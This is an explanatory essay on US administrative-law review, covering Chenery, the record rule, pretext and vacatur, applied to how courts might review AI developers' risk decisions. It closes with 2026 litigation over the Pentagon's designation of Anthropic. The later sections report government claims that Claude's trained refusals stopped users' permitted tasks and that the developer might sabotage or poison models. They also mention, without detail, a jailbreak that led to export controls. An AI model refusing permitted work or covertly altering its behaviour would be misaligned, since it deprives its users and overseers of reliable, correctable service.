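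In *FDA v. Wages and White Lion Investments* (2025), the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had refused to approve flavored e-cigarette liquids because the makers lacked strong evidence that the flavors helped adult smokers enough to outweigh their appeal to young people. An appeals court held that the FDA had unfairly changed its position on which kinds of studies it would accept. The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed, finding that the FDA's earlier guidance had left the question open. But the FDA had also failed to read the companies' marketing plans after calling them critical, and the Court sent the case back for the appeals court to reconsider whether that mistake mattered.

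These decisions support Gersen and Vermeule on scientific judgment itself. An agency may choose between imperfect studies, or act without any, if it says why. Courts can still look closely at what an agency ignored or concealed. But judges may disagree about whether an agency has left a question unanswered or made a technical judgment that needs no further defense. In *Ohio*, the EPA said it had known that states might drop out, and pointed to a clause that kept the plan in force if they did. Justice Gorsuch replied that "awareness is not itself an explanation." Justice Barrett, in dissent, thought that the EPA's method did not depend on the number of states and that its reasoning was clear enough.

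Bolinder wants courts to be even more lenient. Bolinder argues that before the APA, courts struck down only decisions so unreasonable that they expressed "a whim rather than an exercise of judgment," as Justice Benjamin Cardozo put it in 1936. On this view, *State Farm* stated the right test but applied it too strictly to the agency's seatbelt decision, since the agency had explained, "though just barely," why it thought the rule was not worth its cost. Bolinder thinks the end of *Chevron* deference makes it more important for courts to decide first, without deference, what power Congress gave the agency, and only then to review, very leniently, how the agency used it. If courts mix the two steps, they may go back to deferring to agencies on the law.

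The Supreme Court has not gone as far as Bolinder on the second step. It still applies *State Farm*'s four grounds, and in *Ohio* it ruled against an agency that had published a long explanation. The argument is also a poor guide for reviewing AI developers. Under Bolinder's scheme, judges can be lenient about an agency's choices because they strictly enforce the limits Congress set. A company that writes its own safety framework has no such limits unless some other law supplies them, so copying only the leniency would leave very little review.

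### What a developer would have to show

Courts most often justify deferring to agencies on science by citing the agencies' expertise. Agencies employ specialists who have spent years on the same kind of problem, and judges usually presume that these specialists did the work. The Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program paper argues that courts should start checking whether they did, because the Trump administration has cut agency staff deeply. The EPA expected to lose more than 3,700 employees, nearly 23 percent of its January 2025 workforce, while proposing to withdraw its 2009 finding that greenhouse gases endanger health. The proposal relied partly on a handful of outside scientists whom the Secretary of Energy had chosen.

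The paper proposes five questions:

- Does the decision really call for expertise?
- Does the agency still have that expertise?
- Did it consult its experts?
- If it departed from their advice, did it justify this scientifically?
- Can an outsider trace the scientific process?

A frontier developer could probably satisfy a reviewer on the first two, since few people outside these companies know as much about how their models behave. The others depend on what the developer discloses. At Anthropic, for example, a reviewer would need to know whether the two officials who approve a risk assessment changed the experts' conclusion and, if so, why.

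Expertise also covers only part of a threshold decision. The Harvard paper warns that agencies have an incentive to present policy choices as technical findings, because courts defer more to technical findings. A reviewer can check how many volunteers completed a laboratory task, which is a simple finding of fact. The company's specialists deserve some deference when they predict whether a real attacker would do as well. How much risk the public should bear is a question of values, and a biologist has no special authority on it.

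Agencies can answer that last question because they have a public mandate. Congress assigns them the problem, officials answer to an elected president, and anyone may comment on a proposed rule. According to a scholar quoted in the Harvard paper, some courts defer more because of an agency's "somewhat democratic" process than because of its scientists. A developer has none of this, and it earns money if it decides a model is safe to release. That financial interest is a good reason for the vigilance Leventhal showed in *Greater Boston*, even if everyone involved is honest.

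A company can more easily show that it acknowledged uncertainty, as Anthropic's findings on its Mythos models illustrate. But in *Baltimore Gas*, the NRC also explained why its uncertainty would not change a licensing decision. A company that admits doubt about a finding in a system card would similarly need to explain which results were ambiguous and why it would reach the same conclusion even if they turned out badly.

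A developer would also have less excuse for missing evidence. Nobody could observe a repository over 250,000 years, and the FCC could not easily discover how future media owners would behave, but a developer has the model and can run more tests before release. If it relied on a trial with forty volunteers, a reviewer could fairly ask why it did not recruit two hundred.

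## Why can't an agency defend a decision with reasons it thought of later?

A company that had to explain why it tested a model on so few volunteers might find a good reason that nobody had considered before the release. Courts generally don't accept such reasons, known as post hoc rationalizations, from agencies. Under the Chenery principle, they judge an agency's decision by the reasons the agency gave when it acted. The Supreme Court applied this principle in *State Farm* when it disregarded the lawyers' new defenses of the repeal.

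### The managers' shares

C. T. Chenery and the other managers of the Federal Water Service Corporation controlled the company, which owned utilities in thirteen states. A 1935 statute allowed such a company to reorganize voluntarily if the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) found its plan "fair and equitable." Between November 1937 and June 1940, while the SEC considered a series of plans, the managers bought 12,407 of the company's 159,269 preferred shares from the public for about $328,000. Under the fourth plan, those shares would have become common stock with a book value of about $1.16 million, more than 10 percent of the new company's total. The managers openly admitted that they were buying to protect their interests in the company.

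The SEC found no fraud and conceded "honesty, full disclosure, and purchase at a fair price." But it approved the plan only after an amendment made the managers give up the shares for what they had paid plus 4 percent interest. To justify this, it cited court decisions on the duties of trustees and claimed only to be applying their principles.

The SEC lost by four votes to three in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Securities and Exchange Commission v. Chenery Corporation* (1943). Justice Felix Frankfurter found that the court decisions the SEC had cited did not support its order, because courts had never barred officers from trading in their company's stock merely because they were officers. The SEC's lawyers had a better argument, which was that managers largely control the timing and course of a reorganization and that the SEC had studied such reorganizations extensively. Frankfurter accepted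 that Congress had given the SEC the power to act on that ground. But the SEC had not done so, and the Court had to judge its action "by what the Commission did, not by what it might have done."

Appeals courts affirm a trial judge's correct judgment even if the judge gave the wrong legal reason, because they can supply the right one themselves and sending the case back would waste time. But they cannot supply a finding of fact that only a jury may make. Frankfurter compared the SEC to the jury because only the SEC could decide, as a matter of policy, whether this kind of trading harmed investors. A court that upheld the order on that ground would be making the SEC's decision for it.

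Justice Hugo Black, dissenting with two colleagues, thought the SEC had already made its reasons clear. He wrote that the Court could require the agency "to use more words" but could hardly expect the extra words to clarify anything.

The managers then asked the SEC for new common stock on the same terms as everyone else. In February 1945 it refused, still without questioning their good faith. This time it explained that managers draw up the reorganization plan, can amend it at any time, and control accounting and dividend policies that affect the share price. Managers who were also buying shares would be tempted to use those powers to get the public to sell at low prices. The SEC added that nobody could realistically prove the absence of harm in a particular case, so the managers' motives should make no difference.

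In 1947 the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the refusal. Justice Frank Murphy, who had joined Black's dissent, wrote that the earlier decision had rejected only the SEC's reasons. After the remand, the SEC had to "deal with the problem afresh," but it could reach the same result.

Justice Robert Jackson objected that the order, the evidence and the statute were all unchanged, which made judicial review "a hopeless formality." He also mocked the majority for deferring to the SEC's experience with a problem the agency had never faced. His main complaint was that the SEC had taken the managers' profits under a standard that did not exist when they bought the shares. Lawson and Postell (2024) also criticize the 1947 decision, but they do not question the 1943 rule about reasons.

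That rule restricts courts more than agencies. A judge may not uphold a decision for a reason that the agency's lawyers, or the judge, thought of later, but the agency may make a new decision. According to a passage quoted in *Remedial Discretion and Judicial Supremacy*, courts will uphold an unclear decision "if the agency's path may reasonably be discerned." But they will not guess at a theory the agency never expressed.

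### The evidence the agency had

An agency also can't improve its case after the fact by adding evidence. Under the record rule, a court judges the decision on the administrative record, the material that was before the agency when it decided. That is why the officials' sworn statements in *Overton Park* were not enough.

*Camp v. Pitts* (1973) concerned a decision with almost no explanation. The Comptroller of the Currency, who licenses national banks, had turned down an application for a new bank in South Carolina with a brief letter saying that the area did not need one. An appeals court ordered a trial on whether the applicants should get their bank. The Supreme Court disagreed, holding that review had to focus on "the administrative record already in existence." If the letter explained too little, the trial court could ask the officials for sworn statements or testimony about their reasons.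 If the record did not support the finding about need, the court had to send the application back to the Comptroller.

The record is usually much larger than the set of documents an agency cites. It covers what the decision-makers considered directly or indirectly, including staff studies, public comments and evidence against their choice. Agency staff assemble it, and courts presume they do so honestly, but a plaintiff who can show that something is missing may ask the judge to order it added. Many courts let agencies leave out drafts and internal advice. Anyone reviewing a developer's reasons for releasing an AI system would need a similar file.

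The rule also binds the people who sue. In *FDA v. Wages and White Lion Investments, LLC*, the U.S. Supreme Court's e-cigarette case, the companies relied on a study showing that high-school students' demand for devices that use flavored bottled liquids had fallen between 2020 and 2021. The Court would not consider the study because it was outside the record and appeared after the companies had applied.

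Courts recognize a few exceptions. They may accept material that explains technical terms or a complicated subject, but not as evidence that the decision was right or wrong. If a judge can't tell from the record what the agency considered, officials may explain their thinking at the time, as *Overton Park* and *Camp* allowed, but they may not add new reasons.

The remaining exception requires a "strong showing" of bad faith. The e-cigarette companies claimed that the FDA had secretly adopted a stricter test than the one it had published. They pointed to an internal July 2021 memo that called the lack of certain kinds of studies a "fatal flaw." A milder memo followed in August, but the FDA withdrew it eight days later and for a long time rejected every application for a flavored product. The justices still declined to investigate. They accepted the FDA's statement that the memos had played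 no part in its reviews, because courts presume that officials act properly.

### Explaining again or deciding again

*Department of Homeland Security v. Regents* (2020) shows how hard it can be to tell an old reason from a new one. In September 2017 Attorney General Jefferson Sessions advised that the DACA program was unlawful, and the next day Acting Secretary Elaine Duke ended it. A federal judge found Duke's explanation inadequate but gave the department 90 days to improve it. In June 2018 Duke's successor, Kirstjen Nielsen, wrote a memo that left Duke's decision in place. Nielsen repeated that DACA was unlawful, added policy reasons for ending it, and wrote that these outweighed the interests of people who relied on the program.

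When the case reached the Supreme Court, five justices refused to consider the added reasons. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that an agency in this position has two lawful options. It can keep its original decision and explain more fully the reasons it had at the time, without adding new ones. Or it can make a new decision for any lawful reason, as the SEC did in 1945, if it follows the procedures required for a new decision. Nielsen had chosen to defend Duke's decision. Duke had relied only on DACA's illegality, so Nielsen could elaborate only on that reason. Nielsen's discussion of people's reliance on the program therefore came too late.

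Justice Brett Kavanaugh argued in dissent that the ban on later reasons should apply to lawyers arguing in court and not to the official in charge, whose memo, in his view, showed that the department had already weighed the policy questions. Roberts replied that the ban serves the same purposes whoever offers the reason. If an agency could attach new reasons to an old decision, challengers would have to keep changing their case while the decision stayed in force. Kavanaugh's rule is simpler to apply and would save the agency some paperwork, but an official who has already lost once has almost as much incentive as a lawyer to find reasons that will win.

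### When the stated reason is false

Because courts judge an agency's decision by the reasons it stated, an official may be tempted to state a reason that sounds acceptable and keep the real one private. The Supreme Court considered this problem in *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019). Secretary of Commerce Wilbur Ross announced in 2018 that the census would ask about citizenship. He said this would give the Justice Department better data for enforcing the Voting Rights Act, which protects minority voters.

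The documents showed that Ross had begun working toward the question soon after taking office and that staff had then looked for another department to request it. The Justice Department asked for the data only after Commerce approached it, and then declined to meet Census Bureau experts to discuss better ways of getting the data. Some of this evidence came from documents and testimony that the trial judge had ordered. The Supreme Court thought the order had come too early, but it found that additional documents, which the government had since agreed belonged in the record, largely justified the inquiry.

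The Court held, five to four, that the explanation did not match the evidence and was a pretext. Roberts wrote that officials may have unstated motives, including political ones, as long as the reason they state is also genuine. Review would be pointless if courts accepted invented reasons. *Remedial Discretion and Judicial Supremacy* reports that Justice Clarence Thomas, joined by two others, called the holding an "unprecedented departure" that would "transform administrative law."

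It has not yet done so in the Supreme Court. In *Wages*, the justices cited the census case mainly for its warning that inquiring into officials' motives is "a substantial intrusion" on another branch of government. A plaintiff without documents like those that came out in the census case will usually lose on pretext, although challengers made a pretext argument again in 2026 against the Pentagon's finding on an AI company.

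### Whether a faulty decision stays in force

Courts normally order both remand and vacatur when an agency loses. According to the Congressional Research Service's *"Set Aside" and Vacatur Under the Administrative Procedure Act* (2025), federal courts have probably vacated tens of thousands of agency actions since 1946. Vacatur cancels the decision, and the plaintiff generally needs to prove only that the decision was unlawful. An injunction orders particular people to do or stop doing something, and the plaintiff must also show that it is needed to prevent harm that money or another remedy could not repair.

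In August 2026, for instance, a federal appeals court vacated the FDA's refusals to approve several companies' flavored e-cigarettes. Spencer Fane's *Fifth Circuit Determines FDA's E-Cigarette Review Standard Violated Notice-and-Comment Rulemaking* (2026) explains that the court treated the repeated refusals as a rule that the FDA had never opened to public comment. The FDA must "rethink" the standard or adopt it properly, so it could reach the same result again, as the SEC did.

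Sometimes a court remands a decision but leaves it in force while the agency repairs it. The leading case is the D.C. Circuit's *Allied-Signal v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1993). The NRC charged its licensees annual fees. It had excused universities partly because they could not pass the cost on to customers, but had not adequately explained why Allied-Signal, a uranium processor that claimed the same difficulty, still had to pay. The court weighed two factors:

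- how serious the defect is, and so how much doubt there is that the agency chose correctly;
- how much disruption would follow if the court canceled a decision that the agency might later restore.

The judges left the fees in place because they thought the NRC might well be able to justify them, and because vacating them would have forced the NRC to refund money it probably could not collect again. A court would have more reason to cancel a license that rests on a factual finding nobody can support if the company holding it has not yet started work, since canceling it would disrupt very little. Lower courts generally accept leaving a decision in place while the agency reconsiders it (remand without vacatur), according to the Congressional Research Service, but the Supreme Court has never ruled on the practice. Opponents point out that under the APA a court "shall" set aside unlawful action.

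Courts' power to vacate rules is being challenged. In a 2022 argument, the government's lawyer told the justices that a court can only disregard an unlawful rule in the case before it, leaving the rule in force for everyone else. Roberts called this "fairly radical" and joked that D.C. Circuit judges vacate rules "five times before breakfast." But in *Trump v. CASA* (2025), the Court decided that federal judges probably cannot issue injunctions protecting people outside the lawsuit, and the same reasoning might limit vacatur. Crowell & Moring's *Another Court Rules CASA Does Not Limit Universal Relief* reports that lower courts have so far not applied that limit to vacatur.

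Kavanaugh has defended vacatur as a remedy for people whom a rule protects. If fishermen prove that limits on factory wastewater are too weak, an order covering only the fishermen would not help them, because the agency does not regulate them. A post on Notice & Comment, a blog on administrative law, proposes that courts vacate a rule when this is the only way to give the plaintiff full relief, and otherwise protect only the parties. People who feared an AI model would be in the same position as the fishermen, since only an order covering the developer's entire release could give them relief.

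### Mistakes that change nothing

The APA, passed three years after the first *Chenery* decision, also requires courts to take "due account" of the rule of prejudicial error. Under that rule, a judge in an ordinary lawsuit does not overturn a result because of a harmless mistake. The requirement conflicts with *Chenery* because if only the agency can say what it would have decided with proper reasons, a court has little basis for calling the mistake harmless.

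In *Calcutt v. FDIC* (2023), the Supreme Court applied *Chenery* without mentioning harmless error. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which supervises banks, had removed a Michigan bank's chief executive over the handling of a large group of loans, barred him from banking and fined him. An appeals court found that the FDIC had misunderstood the law on which harms it could attribute to him, but upheld the penalties because the record had enough evidence to support them. The Supreme Court sent the case back because the FDIC had discretion over the penalty and so had to decide whether it would choose the same one under a correct view of the law. A remand would be unnecessary if the law required the agency to take that action.

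The Fifth Circuit then treated the exception in *Calcutt* as the only one and refused to excuse the FDA's failure to read the e-cigarette companies' marketing plans. The FDA had argued that the failure was harmless because it had since read and rejected nearly identical plans from other companies. In *Wages*, the Supreme Court held that the Fifth Circuit had read *Calcutt* too broadly. A remand is also pointless when the error clearly had no effect on the decision, such as when an agency relied on many findings of fact and only one was wrong.

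But the Court was also skeptical of the FDA's proposal to make the challenger prove that an error had a "substantial bearing" on the outcome. It preferred Judge Henry Friendly's formula, under which a court should generally remand even if there is a strong possibility that the agency would reach the same result by other reasoning. A judge who thought it 80 percent likely that the FDA would refuse again would usually send the case back under Friendly's formula but probably uphold the refusal under the FDA's. The justices declined to settle the question, and The Regulatory Review's *Recent E-Cigarette Decision Leaves Unanswered Questions* (2025) concludes that the limits of harmless error remain unclear.

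*A Small Step to a Better APA*, by the law professor Nicholas Bagley in Notice & Comment, welcomes the retreat from *Calcutt* but finds part of the reasoning puzzling. The Court wrote that it had never excused a *legal* error because a later decision showed that the result would have been the same. Yet no statute required the FDA to read the plans. The agency had only broken its own assurance that they would matter, and it had direct evidence of how it treated similar ones. Bagley reports that every federal appeals court had already been excusing some errors, mostly in immigration and disability cases, when a factual mistake was minor or the record overwhelmingly supported the result.

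### What the rule is for

In *The Constitutional Foundations of Chenery*, Stack bases the *Chenery* principle on the limits to Congress's power to delegate its authority. Congress must give an agency a standard to follow, and on Stack's account it must also require the agency to state its grounds for using the power. The principle enforces this second requirement. It ensures that officials who answer to the public, and not only their lawyers, have adopted the reasons. Stack rejects the usual justifications because the APA does not mention the principle, and because it cannot be essential to judicial review when courts uphold acts of Congress for reasons that Congress never gave.

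A private AI developer exercises no power that Congress gave it, so this constitutional argument does not apply. The concern for honest deliberation carries over more easily. People who have to write down their reasons before acting may discover that those reasons are weak while there is still time to change course. If they could wait for a challenge, they would only need to find a reason that sounded convincing by then. For this reason, Stack credits the rule with giving officials a strong incentive to attend to their justifications.

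Judge Laurence Silberman argues in the Federalist Society's *Panel Discusses Merits of Chenery* that the rule also keeps judges from slipping their own views into a case, which they could easily do by asking the agency's lawyer a friendly question. Another panelist, Wright, thinks the rule gives challengers an unfair advantage. Wright argues that their briefs are often clearer than their original comments to the agency, and that an agency lawyer who seems to be inventing a new reason may just be applying the agency's old one to a new argument.

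Judges have complained about the burden of this rule for decades. In *Chenery Revisited*, Judge Friendly (1969) found that courts were applying three separate principles under one name. Friendly accepted that courts should usually remand, but approved of a 1964 decision that skipped a pointless remand. Friendly looked for a rule that would settle every case, but admitted that "the grail has eluded me." Judge Patricia Wald, quoted in *Chenery Unmasked*, would have eased the ban on new explanations from government lawyers before any other part of reasoned decision-making, because sometimes "the explanation may be a winner and everyone knows" it. *Chenery Unmasked* argues that courts already "cheat" on the rule and should openly allow later reasons when that is sensible.

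Bagley favors forgiving more errors because he thinks it would hardly change how officials behave. An official who fears a lawsuit is unlikely to do careless work in the hope that lawyers might rescue the decision years later. That is plausible for an agency that constantly faces court review, but less so for an organization that expects few challenges.

Remands also change outcomes more often than the SEC's victory suggests. After the census ruling, the government ran short of time to print the forms and dropped the citizenship question. After *Overton Park*, the Secretary of Transportation reconsidered the Memphis route and decided he could not approve it, and the highway never went through the park.

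## How did courts review the US government's own AI risk determination in 2026?

On March 3, 2026, the Pentagon formally found that using Anthropic's products posed a "supply chain risk" to national security. It made this finding under two statutes, and Anthropic challenged each version in a different court. In August a federal judge in California held that one was arbitrary and that its stated reasons appeared to be a pretext. In September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. The facts were nearly the same, so the disagreement must come from the statutes' definitions of risk, from how closely the judges examined the Pentagon's reasons, or from both.

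### Two limits on military use

American defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude, Anthropic's AI model, since 2024. The Pentagon gave the company a top-secret facility clearance after an 18-month review, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California in *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026). In July 2025, the Pentagon awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million. The terms for military users always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which an AI system could select and attack a target without a human decision.

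In fall 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two on autonomous attacks and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude could not yet carry out autonomous attacks reliably and that surveillance law did not account for what AI makes possible. He also offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

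On February 24 Secretary of War Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to agree. He said that if it refused, the Pentagon would declare it a supply chain risk, or might instead treat it as essential to national security and use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without restrictions. Anthropic refused. On February 27 President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology. About an hour later Hegseth announced on social media that he was directing the Pentagon to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk, that no military contractor could do any business with it, and that the decision was final. The government later conceded that no statute authorized the ban on contractors doing business with Anthropic.

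Hegseth signed two formal findings the following Tuesday. One relied on section 3252 of title 10 of the U.S. Code, which covers the Pentagon's sensitive national security systems, and the other on the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 (the 2018 Act), which covers information technology that federal agencies buy. Lawfare, a publication on national security law, reported after Hegseth's announcement that no court had interpreted either law and that it knew of no American company designated under them.

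### The California ruling

Judge Rita Lin described the administrative record as "slim." The government's whole rationale was a four-page memo by Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, dated March 2, one business day after Hegseth announced the result. Michael was also negotiating the contract with Anthropic, and Pentagon regulations assign these risk assessments to a different official, the under secretary for intelligence.

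Michael wrote that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behavior during a military operation, and that the Pentagon would be relying on "a black box controlled by a hostile party." He wrote that the risk had grown in steps as Anthropic insisted on its terms, claimed "an approval role" in operational decisions, became hostile in the press, and questioned a military use of Claude that its contract allowed.

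Lin found very little support for these claims. Nothing in the record explained how Anthropic could reach a model running on Pentagon systems, and Anthropic had submitted unrebutted evidence that it could not. A deployed model does not change. To update it, Anthropic must train a replacement, which the Pentagon and its cloud providers test before approving. The "approval role" referred to Anthropic's offer to consider exceptions to the two limits if the Pentagon called to ask. An Anthropic executive had raised questions with a contractor about the military use, but Michael identified no attempt to stop it. Amodei had told the Pentagon before the designation that the company had no objection.

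Much of the technical evidence came from a sworn statement by Anthropic's head of public-sector work that was not in the administrative record. Lin accepted it under the record rule's exception for background information and noted that the government also relied on it.

Section 3252 allows the secretary to exclude a supplier only after finding in writing that "less intrusive measures are not reasonably available." The secretary must also tell congressional committees which measures he considered and why they would not work. Hegseth repeated the statutory phrase, but neither the six identical letters to Congress nor anything else in the record discussed alternatives. The Pentagon could, for example, have removed Claude from its systems under its ordinary purchasing powers, with Anthropic's help. NHTSA made a similar mistake in *State Farm* by never discussing a requirement for airbags alone.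 Government lawyers argued that the ordinary powers would not deal with Anthropic as a subcontractor. Lin replied that Michael's memo had not given that reason and existing rules appeared to cover subcontractors.

The government's account of the danger also changed. In a sworn declaration on March 17, Michael warned that Anthropic might shut off or alter Claude during an operation. A week later, he omitted that claim from another declaration and discussed only the risk from model updates. Government lawyers then wrote that real-time access was not the Pentagon's "true concern" and that the threat was "model poisoning," meaning that Anthropic might deliberately corrupt a future version. Lin observed that many military software suppliers could slip something harmful into an update. The government also conceded that Claude was no riskier in itself than other AI models. The only remaining reason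 specific to Anthropic was the Pentagon's distrust of a company that had criticized it in public.

The government asked for the "most deferential" review, arguing in the language of *Baltimore Gas* that it was making predictions within its special expertise. Lin answered that even with maximum deference there was no "articulable basis" for expecting covert sabotage. The Pentagon had not explained why a company that openly refused a contract term would turn to secret attacks, and a judge could see that gap without knowing how to poison a model.

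Lin concluded that the stated reasons appeared pretextual. In *Biden v. Texas* (2022), the Supreme Court had allowed an official to favor an outcome before the agency reconsidered a policy, but that agency then took six weeks to decide. The Pentagon wrote its justification on the next business day and signed the finding a day later. Its supporting documents all dated from March 2 or later, except a vendor's February 26 report that gave no evidence of the claimed risks. No agency had documented a supply chain concern in several years of work with Anthropic.

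Lin also admitted an email from outside the record, under the bad-faith exception to the record rule. On March 4, the day after the formal finding, Michael wrote to Amodei about a draft contract, "I think we are very close here." The ruling did not depend on the email, because Lin thought the record alone already showed pretext. The email conflicts with Michael's description of a hostile company that might interfere with its own software, since a signed contract would not make such a company safe. It would make sense if the danger lay in the contract terms, because better terms would remove it.

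Lin also held that the government had retaliated against protected speech and had violated due process by acting without notice. Lin denied the government's request for remand without vacatur because the errors were substantive and the government had shown no harm from more than five months under a preliminary injunction. The Pentagon could still stop buying from Anthropic.

Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, objected that Lin had given too little weight to the uncertainty created when a vendor reserves control over lawful military uses. Thayer, who supported the government in the Washington case, agreed with Lin that invoking national security cannot end judicial review. The objection is a good argument for changing suppliers, which the ruling allowed, but it has little bearing on whether Anthropic would commit sabotage.

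### The D.C. Circuit ruling

In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), a D.C. Circuit majority held on September 25 that the Pentagon had "ample support" for its finding under the 2018 Act. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the opinion, and Judge Neomi Rao joined it. In April, the court had refused to suspend the finding during the lawsuit. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the court weighed a "relatively contained" financial risk to one company against judges managing the military's AI supply during an active conflict.

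The 2018 Act defines supply chain risk as the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product "or otherwise manipulate" its design or operation to deny or manipulate its function. Katsas held that this definition requires no bad motive, writing that it "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it" (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label*, 2026).

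On that reading, much of the evidence came from Anthropic's own admissions that it trains Claude to refuse certain tasks and that its restrictions had more than once stopped Claude from doing what government users asked. Lin had found one such incident, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, unremarkable because the agency was using the ordinary commercial version and Anthropic had worked promptly to fix the problem. The D.C. Circuit majority also relied on the dispute over the military operation, which had left the Pentagon uncertain whether Claude would perform as needed. Bot Mutiny reports that media accounts in the record connected this dispute to the January operation to capture Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, and that Anthropic suggested the dispute was a misunderstanding.

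Anthropic argued that it had no "kill switch" for deployed models. Katsas replied that the company shapes Claude's behavior when it trains each new version, and that the Pentagon "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber." This argument is better than Michael's original one. Lin had pointed out that testing might reveal an unwanted restriction in a new version, but the Pentagon would then have to choose between that version and an aging one.

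On less intrusive measures, the majority reasoned that Hegseth had preferred "a clean break" to the delay and expense of examining every contractor's use of Claude. It also excused the lack of advance notice, concluding that an earlier chance to object would have made no difference. The Pentagon had sent Anthropic its supporting materials on March 19, Anthropic had responded, and Hegseth had refused on June 3 to reconsider. The majority rejected the free-speech claim because it believed the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because the company advocated AI regulation.

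Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, reading "manipulate" in light of the words around it. "Sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function" describe subversive acts, so Henderson reasoned that a general term at the end of the same list should cover similar acts. Henderson concluded that the law did not reach "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" that the government disliked, and warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse summarizes the dissent as arguing that Anthropic did meet the definition of a risk, but this appears to be a mistake, since Henderson argues the opposite in the passages Bot Mutiny quotes.

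Others shared Henderson's concern. CCIA, a technology trade association that had supported Anthropic in court, argued in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling widens the meaning of "supply chain risk" and leaves contractors less certain of their position. The majority's reading could reach any of the leading AI companies, since they all train their models to refuse some requests. In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) criticized the majority for relying on a dictionary for key points when Congress's own words showed which threats it had in mind.

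On October 13 Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Its main argument, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*, is that the decision exposes American businesses to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands. The court had not announced a decision by late November. Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably grant the request, because it had reversed rulings favoring the executive in three major cases since 2018. Those three cases are modest evidence without a count of the requests the court turned down. Further appeals could keep both cases going for years.

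### Did the statutes or the judges make the difference?

The two laws use similar language, but they differ in a few words that mattered a great deal.

| | Section 3252 | 2018 Act |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the risk | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| Acts covered, besides sabotage and malicious functions | "otherwise subvert" | "extract data, or otherwise manipulate" |
| Effect on the system | "surveil, deny, disrupt, or otherwise degrade" | "surveil, deny, disrupt, or otherwise manipulate" |
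| Less intrusive measures | "not reasonably available" | "not reasonably available" |
| Result | Unlawful | Upheld |

A week after Lin's ruling, the government told the appeals court that the designations were "distinct agency actions," according to MLex's *US government says Anthropic's court win doesn't overturn risk designation* (2026). The D.C. Circuit majority agreed and said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower definition.

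The different definitions explain the main disagreement about evidence. Under section 3252, the Pentagon needed some reason to expect Anthropic to subvert its systems as an adversary would, and it had none. Under the majority's reading of the 2018 Act, it only had to show that Anthropic might limit what Claude would do, which the company openly acknowledged. The definitions also affect whether the Pentagon's stated reason looks like a pretext. If refusing a contract term can itself create a supply chain risk, Hegseth's apparent motive is much the same as the legal justification. If the law requires a threat of sabotage, the refusal cannot justify the finding, and the Pentagon's talk of sabotage looks like an excuse.

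They do not explain the disagreement over less intrusive measures, since both statutes require the same finding. Lin wanted evidence that someone had considered the alternatives. The D.C. Circuit majority accepted that a complete break was quicker and more certain, although an inconvenient alternative may still be "reasonably available." Under the *Chenery* principle, the court can rely on that reason only if Hegseth gave it himself, either in March or when he refused to reconsider in June. The June decision may explain part of the disagreement, because it let the Pentagon respond to Anthropic's objections, while Lin was reviewing the March finding.

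The free-speech claims did not depend on either definition of risk. Both courts knew about the public campaign against Anthropic, but Lin treated it as evidence of the real motive, while the D.C. Circuit majority accepted the contract dispute as the cause. Lin was also reviewing Trump's government-wide order and Hegseth's ban on contractors, which made retaliation easier to infer. Still, the judges differed in how willing they were to question the government's explanation.

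If the courts had swapped statutes, the D.C. Circuit majority might well have ruled for Anthropic, given what it said about section 3252. Lin would probably still have ruled against the Pentagon, because the failure to discuss alternatives and the retaliation were separate grounds. The definition seems to have decided the Washington case but was only one of several problems in California.

Henderson's dissent shows that the meaning of the 2018 Act was uncertain. Once the majority had settled it, the Pentagon's finding was fairly easy to uphold. The wording of a developer's capability threshold could similarly affect how easily its risk decision is upheld, since it determines which evidence a reviewer would expect the company to address.

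### Decisions that courts can barely review

On June 12, Anthropic shut off access to its newly released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models after the Commerce Department imposed export controls on them. Masnick (2026) reported that the government acted because of a jailbreak, a technique for getting around a model's safeguards, and that Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, had told officials about it. The government cited national security, according to Reason's *The White House vs. Anthropic's new AI model* (2026). The models returned on July 1, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026).

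This decision resembled a developer's threshold decision much more closely than the supply chain finding did, because officials were judging whether particular models were too dangerous to make available. A reviewing court might have asked how serious the jailbreak was, whether other companies' models had the same weakness, and why the problem could not have been fixed while some users kept access. But the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts the Commerce Department's actions under it from the APA's judicial review provisions, so arbitrary-and-capricious review is unavailable.

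A company could still argue that the department had violated the Constitution or clearly exceeded its legal powers. A judge deciding either claim can't review whether the evidence supported the decision, and claims about exceeding powers are hard to win. Lin ruled for Anthropic on nearly everything, but rejected its separate claim that Trump had no authority to order agencies to stop using Claude.

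The controls also lasted only 19 days. Lin issued a preliminary injunction less than three weeks after Anthropic sued, but the D.C. Circuit took four weeks to rule on the company's emergency request and 200 days to decide the case. A short ban could easily end before any court had seen the government's evidence.

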